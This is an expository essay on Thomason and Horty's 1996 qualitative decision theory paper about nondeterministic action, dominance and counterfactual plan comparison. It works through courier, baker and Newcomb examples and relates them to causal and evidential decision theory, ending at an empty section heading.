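# Thomason and Horty on Nondeterministic Action and Dominance in Planning

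## The problem the 1996 paper addressed

Qualitative decision theory studies how to make good decisions from preference orderings and partial information, using few or no numbers. Interest in it grew in the 1990s, when AI researchers wanted programs that could plan and act, but found that standard decision theory required more probabilities and utilities (numerical values of outcomes) than people could usually supply. Thomason and Horty's *Nondeterministic Action and Dominance* (1996) was an early attempt to give the subject a logical foundation.

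Richmond Thomason is a logician who has worked on topics from the logic of tense to the semantics of natural language. He was at the University of Pittsburgh in 1996 and later moved to Michigan. John Horty is a philosopher at the University of Maryland who works on logic, artificial intelligence, ethics and law. They had written together since at least 1986, mostly on how a program should reason with rules that have exceptions. They presented this paper at the Sixth Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK), held at De Zeeuwse Stromen in the Netherlands on 17–20 March 1996. It is on pages 229 to 250 of the proceedings, which Yoav Shoham edited for Morgan Kaufmann.

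Thomason (1996), in *Index to Available Material*, a list of his papers, says the paper develops a formal treatment of action in which one can define certain counterfactual conditionals, which are statements about what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. This allows "a qualitative account of certain utility arguments", which are arguments for choosing one plan over another because its results are better. The question is when a planner may prefer one plan to another without probabilities or numerical utilities, in a world where actions can turn out in several ways. The proposed answer uses dominance (roughly, doing at least as well whatever happens and sometimes better), and a soundness theorem is meant to connect it to the numerical theory.

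### Planning with one result per action

A classical planner is a program that searches through possible sequences of actions until it finds one that leads from a known starting point to a goal. For each action, it stores the conditions under which an agent can perform it and the changes that follow. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier and a co-author say that much of the research on classical planning unrealistically assumes complete knowledge of the initial situation and completely predictable effects of actions.

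Suppose a courier has to get a parcel across an estuary by noon, and can either drive over the bridge or take the car ferry. The planner's entry for each action lists the same effect, that the parcel gets across. Either one-step plan reaches the goal, so the planner can return whichever it finds first. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, call this the "simple goal satisfaction" model, in which any plan that ends in a goal situation is as good as any other. But suppose there might be fog, in which case the bridge is slow and the ferry doesn't sail until the next morning. Taking the ferry now has two possible results, one of which misses the goal, but the planner's entry can list only one result.

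Delgrande and Levesque observe in *A Formal Account of Nondeterministic and Failed Actions* (2013) that nondeterminism occurs in all but the simplest settings. An agent may flip a coin, pick up the wrong object, or fail in one of several ways.

The textbook chapter *Deliberation with Nondeterministic Models* describes how planning researchers handle actions that can lead to any of a set of situations. Plans become conditional ("if the ferry is not sailing, turn back and drive") rather than plain sequences, and solutions differ in strength, since one plan may reach the goal whatever happens and another only with luck. This ranking is still coarse. Suppose the courier could try the ferry, turn back in fog, and still make noon. That plan and the plan of driving straight over the bridge would both be certain to succeed. They might differ by two hours and a good deal of petrol, but they would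 rank equally if we considered only whether each meets the goal.

Michael Wellman had made much the same complaint in the 1980s. In his MIT doctoral thesis (Wellman 1988), he described a program that worked on a medical decision problem, and argued that yes-or-no goals are inadequate for choosing among plans that may achieve their objectives only in part or with uncertainty. In the proposal for that work, *Formulation of Tradeoffs in Planning Under Uncertainty* (1987), he wrote that a planner with yes-or-no goals and single-result actions cannot weigh competing objectives under uncertainty, and that decision-theoretic models can do this but do not address how to build a strategy from more basic descriptions of actions.

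### Expected utility and its demands

Decision theory begins with a set of available actions and associates a set of possible outcomes with each. It assigns every outcome ω a utility U(ω), a number for how good that outcome is. It also assigns a probability Pr(ω | a), the chance that ω comes about if the agent does a. The expected utility of an action is then the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by those probabilities:

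EU(a) = Σ U(ω) × Pr(ω | a), where the sum runs over all outcomes ω.

On this account, a rational agent always picks an action with the highest expected utility. Say the courier puts the chance of fog at 0.3. The bridge is worth 10 in clear weather and 7 in fog; the ferry is worth 9 in clear weather and 0 in fog. The bridge's expected utility is 10 × 0.7 + 7 × 0.3 = 9.1 and the ferry's is 9 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 6.3, so the courier should take the bridge.

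That conclusion is surely right, but the courier made up five numbers to reach it, and their exact values matter very little. If the chance of fog were something other than 0.3, the bridge would still be the better choice, because it is better in both clear weather and fog. Thomason and Horty wanted to give arguments of this form a proper foundation.

The demand for numbers matters more for some uses of the theory than for others. In a 1999 survey of qualitative decision theory, Jon Doyle, a computer scientist at MIT, and Thomason grant that quantitative methods work well enough when a person solves a very simple problem by hand. Their doubts are about automation, and they open with the example of a man called Aethelred, who visits a financial planner. Aethelred is restless at work, uneasy about his health and more timid about financial risk than he used to be, and he has formed the goal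 of retiring at 60. He dislikes every scenario the planner sketches, and when asked why he chose 60, he has no very good answer. His reasons for keeping his salary and benefits turn out to be much stronger than his reasons for leaving, and the planner mentions that many early retirees are restless too. He postpones the question for at least five years and plans to get more out of his work in the meantime.

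The example is meant to be ordinary. Neither expected utility theory nor the usual planning formalism provides for someone who is unsure of his own goals, or who revises them for good reasons halfway through a conversation. Aethelred and his adviser also manage, at least in the early stages, without mentioning specific probabilities or utilities. Doyle and Thomason add that the standard theory offers no convenient way to state generic preferences, such as preferring Italian food to Chinese tonight. They also say that it gives little help with people who are uncomfortable with numerical trade-offs or whose preferences are inconsistent, or with explaining a decision in terms the decision-maker would recognise, and that it does not cover decisions in unforeseen circumstances, such as those a cleaning robot meets under a child's bed.

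Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among uncertain prospects are rational in a precise sense, probabilities and utilities can represent them. A defender of the standard theory can therefore reasonably reply that an analyst can recover these numbers by asking about enough hypothetical choices. Doyle and Thomason do not dispute the theorem, but they object that a real decision maker may never have considered the kind of choice at hand, and so may not have the preferences the analyst hopes to elicit. Even someone who has them may lack the time to work them out. Doyle and Thomason also think that asking about hypothetical lotteries is a poor way to interview a person who wants help with a task.

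The 1996 paper addresses two problems narrower than Aethelred's main one, which is that he does not know what he wants. Its method compares plans by a given preference ordering, so it will not help him with that, and neither would expected utility. The first problem the paper addresses is that decision theory needs numbers. The second, as Doyle and Thomason point out, is that decision theory does not explain what an action is or where an agent's options come from.

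The second problem arises because the letter a in the formula above is only a label. An analyst decides which outcomes go with it, and the mathematics doesn't separate what the agent contributes to an outcome from what the weather contributes. A human analyst can keep track of that distinction informally, but a planning program has to build its options out of smaller steps, so it needs a representation of action that makes the distinction explicit.

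### Moments, histories and choices

Logicians already had such a representation. An ordinary timeline is a row of moments running from past to future. If the future is open, the line forks wherever things could go more than one way, which makes it a tree. Formally, the tree is a set of moments with a relation < ("earlier than") that is transitive and never runs in a circle. Each moment may have many futures but must have a single past, which means that if m₁ and m₂ both come before m₃, then m₁ and m₂ are the same moment or one of them comes before the other.

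A history is one complete path through the tree. More exactly, it is a set of moments in which one of any two is earlier than the other, and to which no further moment can be added without breaking this ordering. Malpass (2016), in *Between Ockhamism and the Thin Red Line*, says that histories represent "entire courses of events". Several histories can pass through the same moment, and they share everything up to it.

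Let m be eight o'clock, when the courier sets off and the fog either comes down or does not. If we stop the story at delivery, four histories run through m:

| History | The courier | The weather | The parcel arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | drives over the bridge | clear | at 9.00 |
| h₂ | drives over the bridge | fog | at 10.00 |
| h₃ | takes the ferry | clear | at 9.30 |
| h₄ | takes the ferry | fog | the next day |

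The courier has two options at m, and the tree represents each as a set of histories, called a choice. Driving over the bridge is the choice K₁ = {h₁, h₂}, and taking the ferry is the choice K₂ = {h₃, h₄}. Every history through m belongs to exactly one choice, because the courier must take one option and cannot take both.

Identifying an act with a set of futures captures exactly what the act settles. By driving, the courier excludes h₃ and h₄, but cannot choose h₁ over h₂, even though h₁ would be nicer, because the weather determines which of the two occurs. A nondeterministic action is then a choice containing several histories that differ in outcome. If the weather at m could only be clear, K₁ would shrink to {h₁}, and the act would have one result, as classical planning assumes.

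The phrase "that differ in outcome" is needed because events continue after the parcel arrives. In a fuller tree each of the four histories would go on branching, and nearly every choice would contain a great many histories, most of them differing in ways that the courier does not care about. The usual theory also requires that a choice never separate histories that have not yet divided. If two histories divide only at lunchtime, the courier cannot choose between them at eight o'clock.

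In Doyle and Thomason's description, the 1996 model also attaches values to histories. Its preference relation compares whole histories, each of which records what happens as an agent carries out the steps of a plan. With no uncertainty, a history can just be the sequence of the agent's own actions. When actions are nondeterministic, it also records the acts of other agents and of nature, such as the weather in the table. The standard theory requires each outcome to be specific enough that it cannot come about in two ways that differ in value. A complete history meets this requirement automatically because it includes how things came about. No program could list every complete history, so practical work has to describe histories by a handful of features.

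Delgrande and Levesque object on philosophical grounds to putting the forks in the world. They hold that nondeterminism is a matter of what agents know, and that the world "is most usefully regarded as deterministic". The fog example suits their view, since the state of the air over the estuary at eight o'clock may already determine the outcome, and the courier merely does not know what it will be. The dispute seems to make little difference for a single choice, because h₁ and h₂ can be read as two courses of events that are possible for all the courier knows, and driving leaves both possible on either reading. It matters more when the courier could ring the harbour office before setting off. A tree containing only moments and choices does not represent what an agent knows, so it cannot represent the call as a way of finding out which history is under way. Delgrande and Levesque built their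 account to accommodate such sensing actions.

### Where the tree came from

The tree is older than its use in planning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry *Branching Time*, credits Saul Kripke and Arthur Prior with introducing it. Prior, the founder of modern tense logic, wanted a logic of "it will be the case that" which did not treat the future as already fixed. One way to do this is to evaluate a statement about the future at a moment and along a history. "The parcel will arrive today" is true at m along h₁ and false at m along h₄. Malpass traces this treatment to Prior and to Thomason's 1970 paper "Indeterminist time and truth-value gaps". Thomason's paper also addressed whether the statement is true at m when no history is specified. If it is true along some histories through m and false along others, it is neither true nor false at m.

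This logic of open futures has no agents. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff added them. In their theory, each agent has a set of choices at each moment, and an agent sees to it that something is so when the agent's choice guarantees it. Horty was working within this theory in the same year as the planning paper. His *Agency and obligation* (1996) gives an account of what agents ought to do that adopts Belnap and Perloff's treatment of action, which in turn relies on Prior's tense logic. Thomason was connected to the theory through Belnap, with whom he wrote his first published papers in 1963 (*Curriculum Vitae*, 2016).

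Doyle and Thomason describe the planning paper's formalism as temporal and similar to earlier proposals for planning with several agents and nondeterministic actions. Their description does not mention Belnap and Perloff, so treating the paper's actions as choices in Belnap and Perloff's sense is a reconstruction, though a fairly safe one given who wrote the paper.

Thomason and Anil Gupta published a theory of conditionals in branching time in 1980, and Thomason and Horty wrote on conditionals and artificial intelligence in 1991. The planning paper needed this background because a branching-time tree shows what could happen under each choice, but a planner comparing two plans also has to know what would have happened if the other had been chosen.

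## How the model compares two plans

Suppose the courier drove over the bridge in clear weather and delivered at 9.00. To judge that choice, we have to compare it with taking the ferry, but the tree contains two ferry histories, one clear and one foggy. Thomason and Horty needed a rule for choosing which of the two to use in the comparison. Doyle and Thomason describe the rule in words, so the formulas for it in this report are reconstructions.

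### From preferences to dominance

The model's preference relation on histories is a partial order, so it is transitive but may leave some pairs of histories unranked. For example, the courier can prefer an early delivery to a late one without deciding whether saving half an hour is worth the bridge toll. Doyle and Thomason liken the models to statistician Glenn Shafer's decision trees, except that the models use this ordering instead of numerical utilities.

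A state is a pattern of acts by other agents or nature, such as fog in the courier's case. A selection function takes a plan q and a history h in which the agent follows another plan p, and returns the histories closest to h in which the agent follows q. Doyle and Thomason suggest thinking of these as histories in which the other agents act as they do in h. From h₁ (bridge, clear) the function returns h₃ (ferry, clear), and from h₂ (bridge, fog) it returns h₄ (ferry, fog). In general it returns a set of histories, because the state may leave some things open, such as which side of the car deck the courier's van ends up on.

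Informally, p dominates q when one can be sure that adopting p would give better results than adopting q. The selection function gives "would" a definite meaning. If f(h, q) is the set of histories that it returns, a natural reconstruction of the definition has two conditions:

1. For every history h in which the agent follows p, and every h′ in f(h, q), h is at least as good as h′.
2. For at least one such pair, h is better than h′.

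The bridge plan meets the conditions for dominance, since 9.00 is better than 9.30 and 10.00 is better than the next day. But if the courier also cares about the toll and cannot rank h₁ against h₃, condition 1 fails and neither plan dominates the other.

### Holding the state fixed

An invented example shows why the pairing matters. A baker can set up a stall in the market square (plan p) or at the station (plan q). A rival baker either stays at home (state s₁) or comes out to trade (state s₂). The numbers only rank the four outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

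| | s₁: rival stays at home | s₂: rival trades |
|---|---|---|
| p: market square | 4 | 2 |
| q: station | 3 | 1 |

Plan p dominates q because its outcome is better in each state, 4 to 3 in one and 2 to 1 in the other. We couldn't learn this from the sets of outcomes {4, 2} and {3, 1} alone, since q's best outcome (3) is better than p's worst (2). If we swapped the two entries in q's row, the sets would be the same, but q would have the better outcome when the rival trades, and neither plan would dominate.

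Now suppose that the rival comes out only on hearing that someone has taken the square. Then p brings about s₂ and q brings about s₁. The baker gets 2 by picking the square and 3 by picking the station, so the station is the better choice. The square is still better within each column, but here changing plans also changes the column.

This is why the model needs independence. In stit theory, the logic of agents and choices that Belnap and Perloff began, independence is a condition on the choices available at a single moment. For any combination of one choice per agent, at least one history must belong to all the choices in the combination. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) explains informally that no agent can, by acting, deprive the others of any choice available to them.

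If we treat the weather as an agent, its choices at eight o'clock are {h₁, h₃} (clear) and {h₂, h₄} (fog). To find the ferry history closest to h₁, we intersect the courier's choice K₂ = {h₃, h₄} with the weather's choice that contains h₁, which gives {h₃}. Independence ensures that such an intersection is never empty. If h₄ were missing from the tree, f(h₂, ferry) would be empty, condition 1 would hold trivially for h₂, and the comparison would leave out foggy mornings.

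However, the rival baker can cause trouble even when stit independence holds. If the rival decides after hearing the news, the decision belongs to a later moment, and the rival has no real choice when the baker picks a pitch. All four combinations can still be in the tree, since the rival could stay at home after hearing about the square, even if the rival never would. So stit independence guarantees that there is a history to compare with, but not that this history is what would have happened. For that, the planner must also assume that the agent's choice doesn't influence the state. Doyle and Thomason say that the model makes "independence assumptions concerning the actions of different agents", and those assumptions must also exclude influence to support dominance reasoning.

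### Finding the closest history

Selection functions come from the logic of conditionals. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds at the closest possible world where A holds. A possible world is a complete way that things might be. He and Thomason published a completeness theorem for this logic in 1970. Stalnaker's function returns a single world, so for any B, either B would have been so or its negation would have been. That principle doesn't hold in David Lewis's rival theory of 1973. The planning model is nearer to Lewis on this point because its function can return several histories. For example, if the courier had taken the ferry, the van might have been on the left of the deck in some of those histories and on the right in others, so it wouldn't be true that it would have been on the left, or that it would have been on the right.

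Thomason and Gupta's theory of conditionals in branching time contains no agents. Canavotto (2020) points out in *Where Responsibility Takes You* that it therefore cannot fully capture reasoning about what some people would have done if others had behaved differently. A planner who wants to hold the other agents' acts fixed needs a model that includes those acts.

A larger gap in the conditional logics was that they specify which inferences are valid given a selection function, but not how to find one for a particular situation. Thomason (2007), in *Conditionals and Action Logics*, describes this as solving the logical problem of conditionals while avoiding the epistemological one. Overall resemblance is a poor guide to closeness because small acts can have large effects. If someone had dropped a match in a hayloft, the barn would have burned down, even though a world where the match mysteriously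 went out would be much more like ours. The 1996 model avoids the general problem by using a narrow notion of closeness, on which a history is close if everyone else acts the same.

In the 2007 paper Thomason tries to do better by building selection functions out of the rules that AI researchers write to describe actions. His test case is "If that match had been scratched it would have lighted", a sentence Nelson Goodman used in the 1940s to show how attempts to analyse such conditionals break down or become circular. The model has two matches, each wet or dry, lit or unlit, and struck or unstruck. Oxygen is present or absent. Most of the rules for striking the first match are rules of inertia, such as that the second match stays dry if it was dry before. The others are rules of change. If the first match was unstruck, it becomes struck, and it also lights if it was dry and there was oxygen.

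In the initial state, oxygen is present and both matches are dry, unlit and unstruck. If the first match is struck, the rules determine the whole next state, in which that match is struck and lit and everything else is unchanged. That state is the value of the selection function, so Goodman's conditional comes out true. So does "if the first match were struck, the second would still be dry", a kind of conditional whose truth the abstract theories left unexplained. Striking the same match a second time leads to an "absurd world", which is used to handle suppositions that the model cannot accommodate. The rules of inertia have much the same role here as the condition "the others act as they do in h" has in the planning model.

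Thomason acknowledges several limits. Something outside the model may stop the match from lighting, which AI researchers call the qualification problem. A match that fails at first may light on a second strike, and he thinks this may call for a nondeterministic model. The method covers only some conditionals, since he sees no principled way to handle a supposition of the form "if A or B were so". He worries most about the number of rules. In the worst case, the modeller needs one for every combination of facts that someone might suppose. His extended example, which has two matches, adds a feature for whether they are together, bringing the total to eight. If a supposition can make each feature true, make it false or leave it alone, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. He hopes that independence conditions will keep realistic cases manageable, as they seem to in human reasoning, but someone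 would have to know which things are independent before the calculation starts.

### Plans with several steps

To evaluate a past conditional such as "if I had struck the match, it would have lit", Thomason proposes going back to a suitable earlier state, supposing the strike there, and following forward a history that resembles the actual one "in some way". He says the main problem is making the resemblance precise. Plans with several steps face the same problem. Once the agent departs from p, the other agents are at different moments from the ones they would have reached under p. Their choices there are different sets of histories, so we cannot find "the same act" by looking for the same set.

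Canavotto gives a good example in a chapter based on joint work with Eric Pacuit. David nominates either Max or Maxine to flip a coin, and then bets on heads or tails. Unknown to David, Max and Maxine each have a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin. Max can see which coin he is using and always picks the one that makes David lose. Maxine can't see hers and picks at random. David nominates Max and bets heads, Max flips the two-tailed coin, and David loses. Whether David would have won by betting tails depends on what it means for Max to act as before. If it means flipping the same coin, David would have won. If it means following the same policy, Max would have switched coins and David would have lost anyway. Canavotto takes the second answer to be correct, which seems right.

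Which plans dominate depends on what we hold fixed. One plan is to nominate Maxine and bet tails, and the other is to nominate Max and bet tails. If we hold the coin fixed, the two plans always do equally well. If we hold policies fixed, nominating Maxine dominates, because Max always beats David while Maxine sometimes lets him win. The tree is the same in both cases, so to get the second result Canavotto adds labels for types of action, which let flipping a two-tailed coin count as the same kind of act at different moments. She also adds clock times and marks as "deviant" any act that departs from an agent's default behaviour.

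Policies don't settle every case, because chance events have no policies. Canavotto and Pacuit (2022) study two rival semantics in *Choice-Driven Counterfactuals*. Rewind models, inspired by Lewis, go back to the point of departure and let events run forward again. Independence models respond to well-known counterexamples to Lewis's account. In one, you decline to bet on a coin, someone tosses it, and it lands heads. Most people would say that if you had bet on heads, you would have won. But if we rewind to before you declined and toss the coin again, it might land tails. To get the ordinary answer, we have to keep the result of the toss fixed, because it didn't depend on whether you bet.

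The bridge plan dominates the ferry plan only if the comparison keeps the weather fixed. Suppose the fog comes down, or doesn't, at half past eight, when the courier is already on the way. Rewinding to the courier's choice lets the weather turn out differently, so the history with a foggy bridge has two closest alternatives, a foggy ferry crossing and a clear one. The clear crossing delivers at 9.30 and the foggy bridge at 10.00, so the bridge no longer dominates. Doyle and Thomason's gloss, that the others act as they do in the history h, suggests that the 1996 model keeps the weather fixed. The model does not include a criterion for agents like Max, who respond to what the planner does.

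One remedy, standard in game theory, is to let the state include each agent's whole policy, meaning what the agent would do in response to each thing the planner might do. The rival baker then has four policies:

| The rival's policy | p: square | q: station |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home regardless | 4 | 3 |
| Trade regardless | 2 | 1 |
| Trade only if the baker takes the square | 2 | 3 |
| Trade only if the baker takes the station | 4 | 1 |

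The baker's choice does not affect which policy the rival has, so the two plans can be compared within each row. The station does better in the third row, so p no longer dominates q. This is sensible, because whether to take the square depends on what sort of rival the baker has. However, the number of policies grows quickly. A rival with two possible responses to each of ten events has 1,024 policies, and a plan that does worse under even one of them is not dominant. A planner who uses this method will therefore get fewer wrong answers, but will more often be unable to rank two plans.

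### Whether the forks are real

Delgrande and Levesque would say that the fog and the coin are only unknown. In their theory, flipping a coin is a "virtual action". An agent who sets out to flip a coin performs either a flip-heads or a flip-tails, without knowing which. Their formula Alt(a₁, a₂, p, s) states that an agent who intends a₁ in situation s may perform a₂ instead, with plausibility level p. Level 0 marks outcomes that would not surprise the agent, and higher levels mark greater surprises. Heads and tails both get level 0. A failed flip might get 1, and a coin that lands on its edge might get 2.

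The levels work well when an agent has to explain what went wrong. Suppose a light is on and an agent toggles the switch twice. The agent believes the light is on again, then looks and finds it off. It concludes that one of the toggles failed, but doesn't know which. Levels could also help with a weakness of dominance. If the tree includes a history in which the bridge collapses, the ferry does better in that state, and driving no longer dominates. A planner could compare only the histories at level 0, but could then no longer be sure that the chosen plan does at least as well whatever happens.

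Delgrande and Levesque defend determinism as a useful approximation for everyday reasoning, but they accept that it is false if quantum theory is right, which gives a defender of real branching a place to start. Their formal account also has only one agent, although they see no obstacle to adding more. If other agents are added, a tree can represent a rival who really has two options, and the planner needn't suppose that some hidden fact has already settled which one the rival will choose.

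I think the more important point is that determinism wouldn't remove the need for independence.

Even in a deterministic world, taking a different road might disturb the air enough to change the weather, or placing a different bet might change how someone tosses a coin. The courier therefore has to assume that the fog doesn't depend on the route, whether the weather is undetermined or the courier just doesn't know what it will be.

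### Actions and reactions

A more recent formalism separates the agent's contribution from the environment's without taking a side in that dispute. It extends the situation calculus, a logical language widely used in AI, in which a situation is a history of the actions performed so far. In the standard situation calculus, every action has one result. *The Nondeterministic Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2021) adds a parameter to each action for the environment's reaction. The agent chooses the action, the environment determines the reaction, and the two together have exactly one result.

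In their example, an agent stands at position 0 on a track and can move forward, but the environment determines whether it advances one place or two. Afterwards it will certainly be at position 1 or 2, and possibly at 2. A theory of this kind must ensure that whether the agent can perform an action does not depend on the environment's reaction, and that some reaction is possible whenever the agent can perform the action, so the environment cannot block it. De Giacomo and Lespérance object to treating flip-heads and flip-tails as separate actions that the agent cannot tell apart, because this obscures the difference between what the agent decides and what the environment decides.

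In a tree, an agent's action corresponds to a choice, and the possible reactions correspond to the different ways things can go within that choice. Rostamigiv, Khan and colleagues make this connection explicit in *A Logic of Actual Cause for Nondeterministic Domains*, noting that a sequence of agent actions produces a tree of possible executions. In their example, a robot passes through two risky locations and may become vulnerable on entering each. One fixed sequence of moves therefore has four possible executions, and the robot ends up vulnerable in three of them.

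For comparing plans, however, the formalism has no counterpart to the selection function, because each reaction belongs to a particular action. On the track, the agent can also step back, and the only possible reaction to that is a move of exactly one place. If the agent moved forward and advanced two places, the theory does not identify the same state of the environment for the step back. The two requirements do not help, since each concerns one action at a time. A modeller could fix this by defining reactions that mean the same thing for every action, such as "fog" and "clear". The planner could then hold the reaction fixed and change the action, which is the comparison that dominance requires for a single step.

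## What dominance guarantees a planner

A planner that always prefers dominating plans uses no probabilities, so someone who had them might calculate expected utilities and reject its chosen plan. Thomason and Horty meant their soundness theorem to rule this out. Doyle and Thomason describe the theorem as showing that one can soundly embed any qualitative dominance model in a quantitative decision-theoretic model. On a natural reading, this means that one can add probabilities and utilities to the tree so that a dominating plan also has higher expected utility.

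Doyle and Thomason say in a note that both the statement and the proof of the theorem in Section 7 of the published paper are flawed, and they refer readers to a corrected version on Thomason's Michigan website. Thomason also warns in his list of papers that the published version "contains errors". The list gives its last update as 27 February 1996, less than three weeks before the conference, so the problem may have been found very early, though he could have added the warning later without changing the date. Neither the note nor the list describes the flaw, so it is unclear how much the correction changed.

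### An elementary guarantee

In a simple case, we can prove in a few lines what a planner needs. The argument below is standard and is not the paper's theorem.

Suppose there are finitely many states, and the probability of each state, Pr(s), is the same whichever plan the agent follows. Let U(p, s) be the utility of what happens if the agent follows p in state s. The utilities can be any numbers that respect the preference ordering, which means that equally good results get the same number and better results get a higher one. Then

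EU(p) − EU(q) = Σ Pr(s) × [U(p, s) − U(q, s)], where the sum runs over all states s.

If p does at least as well as q in every state, then p's utility minus q's is never negative. The sum of these differences, each weighted by its state's probability, is therefore at least zero, so p's expected utility is at least q's. It is strictly higher exactly when p does better in some state whose probability is above zero.

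In the two-bakers example, let x be the probability that the rival stays at home (s₁), and treat the rankings from 1 to 4 as utilities. The market square then has an expected utility of 4x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + 2x, and the station has 3x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 2x. The square's expected utility is higher by 1 whatever x is. Other utilities in the same order would change the gap, but the square's expected utility would still be higher.

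The proof also works when a state leaves something open, such as where the courier's van ends up on the ferry. In that state, p's average can't be lower than the value of its worst history. The reconstructed definition of dominance requires that history to be at least as good as q's best, so p's average is at least as high as q's whatever the chances within the state.

A planner that knows only the preference ordering can't guarantee more than this. If q does better in even one state, an agent who is confident enough that this state is the actual one should choose q. If the ordering doesn't rank the two results in some state, we can assign utilities that make either one better. So when neither plan dominates, the right choice depends on information the planner lacks.

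This guarantee covers every set of probabilities and every suitable utility function, whereas an embedding theorem might establish only that some suitable numbers exist. *Subjective Causality* (2024) proves an existence result of this kind for preferences among interventions, which are acts that set a variable to a chosen value. If the preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a causal model, with probabilities and utilities, in which the agent prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. That theorem covers only one-step decisions. It is useful for interpreting an agent whose preferences we already know, but a planner that doesn't know the right probabilities and utilities needs a guarantee that holds for all suitable ones.

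### When a choice is evidence about the state

The proof assumed that the probability of each state is the same whichever plan the agent follows. Suppose instead that the two bakers trained together and tend to have the same hunches about where business will be good. The rival decides the night before and never hears where the other stall is. Still, the probability that the rival stays at home is 0.1 given that our baker picks the square, and 0.9 given that our baker picks the station.

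The usual formula for expected utility, which uses probabilities given the act, gives 4 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.2 for the square and 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.8 for the station. The station scores higher even though the square is better whether or not the rival trades. Making dominance sound in cases like this requires a different formula, which is why Doyle and Thomason say that the theorem leads to the causal version of decision theory. They add that most computer scientists seemed not to know it.

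Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, gave an early statement of the causal theory. They replace the probability of an outcome given the act with the probability of the counterfactual "if I were to do this act, that outcome would come about". The rival has already decided, so the chance that the rival would be at home if the baker took the square is the chance that the rival is at home. The comparison is again 2 + 2x for the square against 1 + 2x for the alternative, so the square is the better choice.

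If the rival did hear the news and react to it, the same 0.1 and 0.9 would measure the baker's influence, and the station would also be the better choice under the causal theory. The conditional formula gives 2.2 and 2.8 in both cases because it uses only the probabilities, which are the same.

Gibbard and Harper's formula can misvalue nondeterministic actions. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose it is indeterminate how the coin would land, so that neither "you would lose $99" nor "you would lose $100" is true. Both counterfactuals then get probability zero, so the bet gets a value of zero and the formula wrongly permits it. The same problem arises in the planning model whenever its selection function returns several histories that differ in value.

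Lewis published a more general formula in 1981:

U(a) = Σ Pr(K) × V(a, K), where the sum runs over the dependency hypotheses K.

A dependency hypothesis is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what the agent does now. V(a, K) is the value of doing a if hypothesis K is true. A hypothesis can specify chances, so the bet on a fair coin has the correct value, −$99.50. If we read each state s in the elementary proof as a dependency hypothesis, and U(p, s) as an average over the histories that s leaves open, the proof applies directly to Lewis's formula.

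Gallow stresses that "causal" here refers to what the agent can influence. In one case he discusses, you want a window broken and someone else's rock is about to break it. If you throw a rock too, yours will knock the other one aside and break the window, but throwing takes some effort. Your throw would cause the breakage, but it wouldn't affect whether the window breaks. Not throwing is better by the effort it saves, so dominance gives the right answer.

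### The evidential reply

Defenders of the conditional formula, called evidential decision theorists, mostly argue about Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would leave the open one. Your choice can't change what is in the closed box, so taking both boxes dominates. But people who take only the closed box usually leave much richer. Lewis thought taking one box was "managing the news", since the choice gives you good news about something you can't control.

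*Metatickles and Ratificationism* describes several replies open to evidential decision theorists. The bluntest is "Just one box for me, thank you." The equivalent for the bakers is that those who choose the station average 2.8 and those who choose the square average 2.2. A subtler reply is that an ideal agent who applies the evidential theory properly will take both boxes anyway. One argument for this is that the baker can notice the hunch before acting on it, and choosing the square may then provide no further evidence about the rival. If so, the probability of s₁ is the same for both plans, and the conditional formula also favours the square. This argument applies only to agents who know their own motives well enough.

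Richard Jeffrey, whose work is the standard source for the evidential theory, argued in *The Sure Thing Principle* (1982) that dominance is acceptable if suitably qualified. An obvious qualification is that the choice must not be evidence about the state. Many planning problems satisfy it. Once the courier has looked at the sky, the decision to drive gives no further evidence about the fog, so under both theories the courier should take the bridge.

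*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) rejects the dominance argument in Newcomb's problem for another reason. If the predictor worked by modelling the agent's decision procedure, on this view a different choice should come with a different prediction. Every method of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance, so we can't use dominance as a neutral test between decision theories. This seems right, and it limits what the soundness theorem could establish. The planning model's selection function holds the other agents' acts fixed, which already amounts to taking the causal side in Newcomb's problem.

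### Ruling out bad plans

Wellman's medical program, SUDO-PLANNER, shows how much a planner can do without exact numbers. Its test case came from the files of the New England Medical Center. The patient has a large aneurysm, a bulge in the main artery of the abdomen that could burst. Surgeons can repair it, but the patient also has coronary artery disease, which makes a heart attack during the operation more likely. Disease in the arteries to the brain adds a risk of stroke. Doctors can test for these conditions or treat them before deciding on the repair.

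The program has information about the direction of each effect but not its size. For example, a larger aneurysm is more likely to burst, and worse coronary disease makes the repair more dangerous. This is enough to rule out the strategy "repair the aneurysm if and only if the test shows severe coronary disease". If the repair is worthwhile for a patient with severe disease, it is even more worthwhile for a patient with mild disease, so always repairing is at least as good as the strategy. If the repair isn't worthwhile for a patient with severe disease, never repairing is at least as good. The program can therefore discard the strategy without determining which case holds.

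By similar reasoning, a sensible policy repairs the aneurysm only when coronary disease is below some threshold. A bypass operation relieves the disease, so performing one first can't lower that threshold. The program can't determine the threshold or whether this patient should have the repair. Wellman says it plans only "up to tradeoffs", which some other method has to resolve.

Wellman's notion of dominance is more powerful than a state-by-state comparison. Some patients with severe coronary disease would survive the repair and benefit, and some with mild disease would die during it. In those states the bad strategy does better than its competitors, so state-by-state dominance can't exclude it. Wellman's program can, because it reasons about expected utility and uses information about which way the probabilities move. The 1996 model doesn't need that information, but it rules out fewer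 plans.

Researchers still use dominance to simplify a problem before solving it by other means. Tollund and Torralba (2026), in *Make Yourself Special*, use it to turn a planning task into a simpler one whose optimal solutions are also optimal for the original task.

### Plans of different sizes

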